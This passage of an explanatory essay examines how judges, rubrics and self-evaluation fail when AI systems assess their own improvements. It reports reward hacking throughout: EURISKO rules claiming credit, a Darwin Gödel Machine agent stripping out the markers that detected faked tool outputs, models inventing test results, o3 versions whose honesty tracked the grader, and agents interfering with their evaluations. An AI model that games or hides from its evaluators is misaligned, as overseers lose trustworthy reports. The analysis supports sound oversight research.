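The formula also places every option on a single scale, even if no such scale fits the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers whichever recipe in the table wins on more criteria. The rented chips beat the smaller model on speed and reliability, the smaller model beats the checked solutions on speed and cost, and the checked solutions beat the rented chips on cost and reliability, so the preferences form a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting strengths are equal, and the formula predicts a 50% chance for each choice, although this judge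 chooses the same way every time. A gate with this judge could replace the rented chips with the checked solutions, then the smaller model, then the rented chips again, accepting each change as an improvement even though the system ends up where it started.

Equal strengths can also result from disagreement. About half the experts will pick each of two recipes if they are all indifferent, but also if half strongly want speed and the other half strongly want reliability. The formula gives the same scores in both cases, but in the first the developer can choose at random, while in the second, whichever recipe the developer chooses, half the experts will think it a mistake. The developer can tell the cases apart by keeping each expert's choices separate and letting experts answer "about equal" or "cannot compare".

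*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of pairs of designs, books and other products in which experts had marked one item as better. The better item was on the same side in 92% of the pairs, so a judge could have scored 92% by always choosing that side. Randomising the sides brought the split to almost exactly half. If the sides aren't randomised, a developer who rewards a model for agreeing with experts may only teach it to favour one side.

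### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. In 2025 developers began to use rubrics widely as training rewards for work that no program can check. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues published one such method that year. A language model writes a separate rubric for each question, guided by a good reference answer. A second model then scores new answers against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. In their tests on medical questions, models trained this way did better than models trained on a judge's single overall grade, given without a rubric.

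Rubrics make the weights visible, so people can argue about them before training starts. They also replace a vague question ("is this a good proposal?") with several that a judge can answer more consistently. But the items are only signs of quality, and a system can produce them without the quality. For example, the developer's rubric for research proposals might give two points for naming a baseline, two for planning repeated runs, and one each for a cost estimate, a list of risks and a discussion of earlier work. The agent could propose to test whether the worked solutions should use British or American spelling, include every item, and earn all seven points. A proposal to check whether the worked solutions contain systematic mistakes would earn only six if it left out the cost estimate.

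The developer can add an item for importance to the rubric, but a judge then has to assess importance, and the rubric was meant to replace that judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains of a similar fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which in his view is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. He was describing his impression of the finished model and did not examine its training, so it is unclear whether a rubric caused the fault.

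### Written feedback in place of a number

An evaluator who has found what is wrong with a proposal usually knows more than any score can convey. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that keeps this knowledge. An evaluator, which can be a person, a program or a language model, writes down what worked in a candidate and what did not. A language model acting as editor then reads the best candidates so far, along with all the accumulated comments, and writes a new candidate. These two steps repeat for up to a thousand rounds. The editor's weights never change, because everything the system learns is in the text.

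The Stanford team's main example is the search for molecules that bind to a protein, a first step in designing a drug. Their scoring formula gave one molecule 5.04 and another 4.24. The written breakdown was more useful, explaining that the higher-scoring molecule had better drug-like properties but bound less tightly because it lacked a basic amine, a chemical group that lets the other molecule form a strong link to the protein. The obvious next step is to add an amine to the higher-scoring molecule, and the scores alone would not have shown this.

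For several proteins, the method found molecules that scored above 99.9% of a database of 260,000 compounds. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning program built for this job, needed on average 3.8 times as many runs of the simulator that estimates binding. Some of that advantage probably comes from the chemistry in the language model's training data, which REINVENT could not use. The method also did better than a common reinforcement-learning algorithm at improving prompts for language models.

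Written feedback can approve one part of a decision and correct another, which no single score can do. For example, "The worked solutions helped, but use half as many" supports the idea and corrects the amount. Written feedback would also ease the shortage of information when results arrive late, since a page of comments on each of four successors a year could teach the agent far more than four scores.

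The comments have to be true, however. In the molecule search, standard software computed the chemical properties and chemists already knew what an amine does. But when a successor's prose gets worse after dozens of simultaneous changes, nobody may know why, and a fluent but wrong explanation could send the agent in the wrong direction for months. Noise in a score, by contrast, tends to average out over many trials. Written feedback also still requires weights. Feedback Descent keeps only the best few candidates, so it needs a way to rank them, and in the molecule search it used a formula that combined tightness of binding with drug-likeness.

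### TASTE: choosing between safety proposals

All these methods need a judge, and the natural way to test one is to see whether it agrees with experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Unlike Jaffe and Sherburn, who used experimental results, they scored taste by agreement with researchers, because much safety work concerns future systems that nobody can experiment on yet.

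Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions could have led to them, and after some additions and pruning, 45 questions remained. The same model drafted 80 new proposals per question. Automatic filters and an AI agent, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all, partly by favouring drafts that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this preference raised the quality of the set but made it less novel.

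Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four to each question. They scored every proposal from 1, for typical output of a language model, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might propose, and said how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

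To estimate how well people would do, they compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had taken no part in the labeller's discussion, and found 77% agreement. Removing different pairs to enforce the limit of ten would have given between 70% and 82%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues point out that these included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

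Chance is a large factor with so few pairs. A judge who tosses a coin for each of 92 pairs gets 50% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points. Luck alone would therefore put about 95% of coin-tossers between 40% and 60%, and a score has to fall below about 40% before it suggests anything worse than guessing. The true uncertainty is larger, since the same proposals recur in several pairs. And Fable 5 was the best of 19. If 19 independent judges all tossed coins, the best of them would on average score close to 60% as well.

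Fable 5 seems to have done more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose about as much when it marked proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is more than three standard errors above chance. Since its total was only 60%, it must have got about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. This is probably because models favour the proposal that answers the question more directly, even though they are told that all the proposals answer it well enough. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. So Fable 5, the best model, seems to judge most pairs fairly well but make a consistent mistake on the rest, which a developer could perhaps fix with a better prompt.

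The human figure needs to be interpreted just as carefully. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, the researchers' judgements matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Even when a researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of two points between proposals, the match was 59% for proposals that answered different questions and 46% for proposals that answered the same one. After discussion, with the same filters, these figures rose to 79% and 83%. A researcher working alone might therefore do no better than Fable 5. Another reader worked out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used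 few tokens and no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes as follows.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
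| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or missing knowledge, which discussion can clear up. Others come from different expectations, which experiments could in principle settle. A fifth come from weighing considerations differently. These are trade-offs, and the label for them records what one researcher cares about.

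### Sound or unsound

A research agent often needs to know whether a proposal is worth running at all, which comparing it with another proposal does not show. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can tell if the method in a proposal could work before anyone runs it. The labels come from reviewers' comments on the research, and experts who saw only the proposals also judged 327 of the 1,099. The experts' judgements are a useful check because a reviewer with a finished paper may spot a flaw that the proposal doesn't reveal, and a model should not be penalised for missing it.

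A judge that approves proposals too readily wastes the most experiments when few proposals are sound. Suppose that 300 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are sound, and that its judge approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the others. The judge passes 270 sound proposals and 420 unsound ones, so about three in five of the resulting experiments are wasted. A stricter threshold would help only if the judge tends to give sound proposals higher scores than unsound ones.

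### How well do human reviewers agree?

Reviewers for a scientific conference face a similar task with much more information, since they see the finished paper and its results. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22% of the papers, and if both had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

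In 2021, when the conference was several times larger, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with another committee.

The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 74% of papers in 2014, and the TASTE researchers agreed on 77% of pairs. Chance alone would give 65% agreement between two committees that each reject most papers, but only 50% between two people choosing between two proposals. The NeurIPS committees therefore removed about a quarter of the disagreement that chance would produce, and the TASTE researchers removed about half. However, the NeurIPS committees had to decide every borderline paper, while TASTE kept only pairs that a confident researcher had placed far apart. A model that agreed with one NeurIPS committee on three-quarters of papers would match it about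 as well as the second committee did, but would still be a poor guide to which papers deserved acceptance.

### What agreement with experts can establish

High agreement with the experts shows that a model could stand in for them on cases like those in the test. A developer could then get opinions in minutes on thousands of proposals that no expert has time to read. Low agreement on pairs where the experts agree with each other shows that the model can't yet stand in for them.

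The highest score worth aiming for is below 100%. Assume that one proposal in each TASTE pair is better, and that each researcher independently spots it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this to 0.77 gives *q* ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore agree with the labels 87% of the time, because the other labels are wrong. A model that scored 95% would have learnt to copy the labellers' mistakes. By the same reasoning, Fable 5's score of 60% means that it finds the better proposal about 64% of the time.

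The calculation fails if the researchers share a mistaken belief. They would then agree more often than they are right, and this could not be detected from their agreement alone. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, a model with better judgement than the experts would score lower when it disagreed with them. The risk is greater in TASTE because one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past preferences, the models often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Rewarding models for agreement would strengthen their reliance on such rules.

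Evidence about whether experts' preferences predict results is mixed. When Cortes and Lawrence later looked up the citations of papers submitted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected ones. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but not rank good ones. Recognising weak candidates may be enough for a gate, since its main purpose is to keep bad changes out.

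Proposals are harder to judge than finished papers. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned research idea written by either a person or a language model. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had found the models' ideas more novel than people's. Once the projects were finished, reviewers' scores fell much further for the models' ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The reviewers who saw only the proposals had apparently given credit for promise that the experiments did not bear out. Reviewers in the newer *IdeaTaste* study, who didn't know who had written what, were less impressed. They rated AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared,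 which counts against the hope that models are finding good directions that people have overlooked, although these ratings are also opinions about how the projects would turn out.

Labelling ideas by their results avoids the problem, but only where results exist. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* uses 11,488 pairs of ideas with published benchmark scores, more than a hundred times as many as TASTE has. Such records cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying and goals that a benchmark measures. A developer would have to run some of the proposals its experts rejected to learn whether their preferences are worth training on.

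## Letting the system judge its own changes

In about 1981 Douglas Lenat noticed that one of the rules in his program EURISKO had earned almost the highest possible score without discovering anything. EURISKO raised a rule's score, called its worth, when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat found that whenever another rule discovered something promising, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He struggled to prevent such tricks, because the rules could rewrite any safeguard he put in the program. In the end he moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not change it.

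EURISKO did better when success was measured by something outside its own bookkeeping. In 1981 a fleet of spaceships it had designed with Lenat won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*, after many simulated battles under the game's rules.

A language model that judges its own changes can go wrong in the way EURISKO did, and in two other ways. Suppose the current model writes worked solutions to train its successor and then decides which to keep. If it has learned a false theorem, it will use the theorem in its solutions and accept it when checking them (a shared blind spot). If it rates its own style as clearer than a textbook's, it may keep its own solution and drop a better one from the textbook (self-preference). If it writes thousands of solutions and keeps the ones it scores highest, the selection will favour any flaws it wrongly rewards, even if they were rare at first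 (optimisation against the judge). A separate judge removes self-preference, but it may have the same blind spots, and training can still optimise against it.

### Shared blind spots

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains shared blind spots with a simple model of software development. An agent interprets a specification, writes both the program and the tests from that interpretation, and stops when the program passes its tests. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests are wrong in the same way, so the program passes anyway.

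The damage depends on how many harmful changes the judge misses. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, 800 good and 200 harmful, and its judge accepts 90% of the good ones.

| Harmful changes the judge misses | Harmful changes accepted | Good changes accepted | Harmful share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 39% | 78 | 720 | 9.8% |
| 60% | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |

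All three judges approve good changes at the same rate, so a developer who tested them only on good changes would see no difference. Running the worst judge twice does not help if it misses the same harmful changes each time. If two judges each missed 60% of harmful changes but made independent mistakes, requiring both to approve a change would let through only 36% of the harmful ones. The harmful share of accepted changes would fall to 10%, but the pair would also reject 19% of good changes instead of 10%.

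The middle row uses a rate measured in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The study rebuilt each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with that of the agent's own checks. The agents almost always checked their work, and their checks passed 90% of the correct solutions but caught only 61% of the wrong ones. Solutions that passed were correct only 52% of the time, much less often than in the table, because most first attempts were wrong. The checks were still useful. When an agent reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time, and the agents' success rate rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

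Some of the missed errors come from thin testing rather than blind spots. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which agents wrote and submitted faulty engineering simulations. In 73% of the runs the agent's tests did not cover enough cases, in 70% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. Language models classified the runs, and a run could fall into several categories. More careful testing might have caught many of the other errors, but an agent that repeats its own error in its tests can test thoroughly and still miss it.

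Writing more tests does not necessarily help an agent. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that having agents write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to their success at fixing bugs in real software. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes one reason. Agents in that study wrote programs to check other programs' solutions, and some of these checkers imposed conditions that the task did not justify, such as a restriction on which files a solution could change. For half of the 16 faulty checkers examined, the agent had tested the checker only on solutions that met the unjustified condition. More tests on such solutions would also have passed, so they would not have revealed the fault.

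Reading the code more critically does not seem to help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) showed finished code to several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and asked whether it was correct. The models were right only 53% of the time, and self-preference probably played little part, because they did not know who had written the code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents build software features in several stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. When one stage had failed, the agent missed the error throughout the next stage about 95% of the time.

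Repeated self-criticism does not make up for missing information. In the ten-round experiment in DeVilling's *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models without outside feedback changed their answers less and less, even when the first answer left room for improvement. Their accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly. A single outside check, such as a calculation, increased the amount of change by 28% just afterwards, but more revision does not necessarily mean better answers.

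*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured quality directly. Agents searched the web and wrote reports on 50 difficult questions, and a language model scored the reports against criteria written by experts. Each agent then revised its report after either reflecting on it without help or receiving outside feedback about gaps in its research.

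| Model behind the agent | First report | Change after self-reflection | Change after outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | +2.4 | +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | +0.1 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | −0.5 | +8.2 |

When the agents reflected alone, they searched more but did not direct their searches at what was missing. GPT-4.1, for example, met 16% of the criteria it had previously missed but no longer met 15% of those it had previously met. The comparison makes outside feedback look better than it is, because the feedback was based on the same criteria that determined the score. A second round of outside feedback had mixed results, with GPT-4.1 losing 5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gaining another 4.

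### Favouring one's own work

A judge that sees everything relevant may still give its own work too much credit, an error called self-preference. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked language models to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time without special training. Models that the researchers trained to recognise their own writing better also came to prefer it more. Removing the author's name from a proposal may therefore not make a judge impartial.

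Koki Wataoka and colleagues later found that judges overrate text they find easy to predict, even if another model wrote it. Self-preference may therefore be mostly a preference for familiar text. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

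Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge that adds 0.5 to the strength of its own work will prefer that work to something equally good 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 62% of the time. With this bias, the agent that proposes to replace web pages with its own worked solutions would tend to approve the change. A preference for the familiar could also count against real improvements. If a successor reasons in a new and better way, its predecessor may find the successor's work hard to predict and mark it down.

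### Training on one's own verdicts

Developers have also used a model's own judgements as its reward signal. In January 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published "Self-Rewarding Language Models". They first gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, some training in following instructions and judging answers. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. Further training made its top-scoring answers more likely and its lowest-scoring ones less likely, and the retrained model then repeated the process.

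After two rounds, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in 20.4% of comparisons, up from 9.9%, as judged by another GPT-4 model. Its judgement also improved a little, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with human rankings. But its answers had more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the higher win rate may reflect length rather than quality.

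In July 2024 Tianhao Wu and colleagues added another layer of judging, which they called Meta-Rewarding. Their model answered prompts, judged its answers, and then judged its own judgements, so that training could improve its judging as well as its answers. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, went from winning 22.9% of comparisons to 39.4%, even after a correction for length. The method is still circular, because the same model fills all three roles. In both studies the researchers could see the progress only because they used a judge from outside the loop, which was also a language model.

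According to Chen and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that rewards that rise with a model's own confidence systematically favour confident mistakes, so training strengthens the errors the model is least likely to question. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that if a developer updates a judge using work the judge itself selected, its blind spots may worsen with each round. This is plausible, but they present no experiment that shows it.

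### Optimising against the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can become unreliable once a system is optimised to score well with it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They could not ask people to judge everything, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's scores, then optimised a language model against each smaller model separately. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

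One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by a distance *d*, where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They found that the true gain in quality followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* describes how useful the judge is at first and *β* how quickly its errors take over. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and disappears at twice that distance. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, quality peaks when the system chooses the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level only when the system chooses the best of 24 million.

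Picking the best of a few dozen candidates is therefore fairly safe with such a judge. But training can move a model much further from its starting point than selection, so it is more likely to pass the peak. Larger reward models gave a higher peak in the OpenAI experiments. Thomas Coste and colleagues later reduced the problem by combining several reward models. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

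The Darwin Gödel Machine, a practical descendant of Schmidhuber's design, shows how a self-improving system can defeat even an evaluator that is hidden from it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading, editing and running code. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, never changed. Each round of the search had four steps.

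1. The search picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every version has some chance.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the improvement.
4. The benchmark scores the new agent, which joins the archive if it can still edit code.

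Keeping weaker versions proved useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

There is good evidence that these gains were real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, while the original agent scored 14.2%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replacing the model used during evolution, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems and the original agent solved 19%. The system proposed its own changes but did not judge them. People had chosen the benchmarks, and the agents could not edit the search procedure.

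Zhang and colleagues then tried to stop Claude from inventing test results. In long sessions, it sometimes claimed to have run a test when it had used no tool, and made up the output. The researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever it really used a tool. A hidden function then looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model had faked a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points.

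One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the false claims. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers from its code, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The hidden function then detected nothing suspicious, although the model could still invent results. As in EURISKO, the system could edit the records behind the evaluator's verdict, even though it could not edit the verdict itself. Hiding the function helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when the agents could read the function.

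A model can also learn to work out what its judge rewards. It can then exploit any difference between that and what the developer intended, even if the judge's code has no flaw. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

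| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the trend matters for self-improvement, because a system that trains for many rounds on one judge's verdicts has many chances to learn what that judge rewards. Training a model to cheat seems to make its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 86 percentage points in these versions, compared with 33 in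 the original model.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its agents also interfered directly with their own evaluations.

### When the system writes its own tests

All three problems can occur together when a system rewrites its tests along with itself. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model received its current program and the results of its own tests, then submitted a new program and new tests. A hidden evaluation measured how well the programs played.

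At the end, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on their own tests in all five games, including Pong, where the program lost every point. Random play does almost as badly at Pong, so the six Pong programs among the 15 were only slightly worse than random. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but lost it in later edits. In one run, the Breakout score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

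The agents may have got these results without cheating. The hidden evaluation also made the games less predictable, for example by sometimes repeating the player's last action, and the agents were not told this. Their tests may have been reasonable for the game without these changes. A developer faces the same difficulty when users behave differently from what the system's tests assumed.

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies. Forbidding the agents to weaken their tests made the final Breakout score worse for four of six models, and so did requiring each new program to beat a trivial one. A hidden audit worked better. It compared each new program with the current one in games the agent never saw, and restored the current one if the new program clearly lost. The agent received only "accept" or "reject". All six models finished with better scores than without protection, with Gemini 3 Flash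 rising from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of a human player.

Part of the benefit came from being able to restore an earlier version. When Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each condition, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden audit. A gate that used the agents' own tests, but could also restore the old program, reached 13.9. In this comparison, the outside evidence added only 1.5 points, although its advantage was larger for most models in the main experiment. Each model had only a few runs, and scores varied widely.

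Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let *α* be the chance that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and *β* the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. The judge in the table that rejects 10% of good changes and misses 60% of harmful ones needs a TV of at least 0.3. To miss only 10% of harmful changes, it would need at least 0.8. If the agent's tests cannot produce evidence that distinguishes good changes from harmful ones, thinking harder about the results will not help. Unlike the impossibility theorem about gates, this limit does not depend on a specially constructed program.

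### Easier checks, separate judges and outside evidence

One reply to these problems is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A model that cannot find the factors of a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. A system could therefore test its successor on problems that it cannot solve itself but whose answers it can check.

Self-checking has worked best in programming, where running the code gives the model information it did not have. *TDD-Agent* (2026) has a model write tests before it writes code and then improve both together. This produced better code than other methods, although many of the remaining failures came from tests that missed a defect. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check its own code as well as write it. Training allowed at most three rounds of writing and checking per problem,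 but the model continued to improve its code for more than 20 rounds when allowed to keep going.

But checking work is not always easier than doing it. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed between 66% and 84% of the programming requests in a long series, whereas models asked to review finished code were right only 53% of the time. In the engineering study by Hamdi and colleagues, the model that was best at writing code succeeded in 87% of its attempts, but only half of the tests it wrote accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. *ReVeal* closed this gap by training on problems whose solutions a computer could check reliably. It is harder to teach a model to judge training recipes, because nobody has a comparable supply of recipes whose long-term effects are known.

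Another reply is to use a separate judge. When Hamdi and colleagues gave the writing and testing to two separate agents, the chance that three attempts would all succeed rose to 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for a single agent. This was an exploratory trial on 17 tasks, but it suggests that a tester who did not write the code makes fewer of the same mistakes. Using a model from another company should help further, though perhaps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. (Debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, tries to give one of them a reason to expose the other's mistakes.)

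A developer can also freeze the judge while the system changes. A frozen judge cannot gradually come to accept the system's bad habits, and its scores remain comparable across rounds. But over many rounds the system can learn the judge's weaknesses, as in Gao's experiments, and it may start to produce work that the judge cannot understand. The developer then needs a new judge and must decide who will judge that one. If the judge evolves with the system, the developer faces the same decision more often.

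Outside evidence can also break the circle, even if it is infrequent and gives little detail. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. Without outside feedback, the agents finished with fully working code 51% of the time on average. This rose to 59% when agents that failed a request learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. With this feedback, however, they also broke previously working code in 3 to 9 percentage points more of the series.

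Chen and colleagues conclude that systems that learn only from their own output degrade, but that nobody has established how much outside information is needed to prevent this.

A developer with few outside checks might do better to use them for testing the judge than for checking individual changes. For example, the developer could pick 30 accepted changes at random and find out what each one did. If the judge in the table that misses 60% of harmful changes had accepted them, the chance that none was harmful would be only about 1%, compared with about 44% for the judge that misses 10%. A sample of this size would therefore very likely expose a bad judge. If the judge proved good enough, the system could go on judging the rest of its changes.

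Thirty such checks might take a few days for changes to a prompt or a tool. But each check of a change to the training recipe would need at least one full training run, so at four runs a year the developer would wait seven and a half years for 30 checks to show whether the judge was reliable.

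## Accepting many changes one after another

Even a gate that wrongly accepts only 5% of useless changes will accept about ten if a system proposes 200 of them. Later changes then build on these accepted ones. A developer can respond by rechecking accepted changes and undoing those that did not help, or by requiring stronger evidence before accepting any change.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

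Jürgen Schmidhuber took the first approach in the 1990s, a decade before the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that runs only once and collects rewards as it goes. Some of its actions change its policy, the rules by which it chooses actions. In one version, the learner solves a maze by searching through short programs, then makes the instructions in the successful program more likely in future searches. This change may help with the next maze or send the search in the wrong direction.

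Before each change the learner saves the old settings, the time and the total reward so far. At occasional checks, the success-story algorithm compares the reward per unit of time since each surviving change. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and the surviving changes happened at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the algorithm enforces

*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

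The average rate measured from each surviving change must therefore be higher than the average rate measured from the surviving change before it. If the latest change fails this test, the algorithm restores the old settings and tests the next most recent change in the same way.

Suppose a learner earns 100 points in its first 100 days and then makes change A. It makes change B on day 200 and change C on day 400, and runs a check on each of three days.

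| Day of check | Total reward | Per day since start | Per day since A | Per day since B | Per day since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 1.50 | – | – | Keep A |
| 400 | 610 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.80 | – | Keep A and B |
| 500 | 670 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 0.60 | Undo C, then B |

The algorithm handles late outcomes by measuring each change's reward rate up to the present. The rate since A includes everything the learner earned after B, so A gets credit if it made B possible. But a check can come too early. Suppose B took a long time to increase rewards and the total on day 300 was only 370. The rate would then have been 1.20 points per day since B and 1.35 since A, so a check that day would have undone a good change. Because nobody knows the delays in advance, the learner's own policy can trigger or postpone checks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment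 with the Success-Story Algorithm*, says that the learner thus learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. However, the learner could also postpone a check that would undo its latest change.

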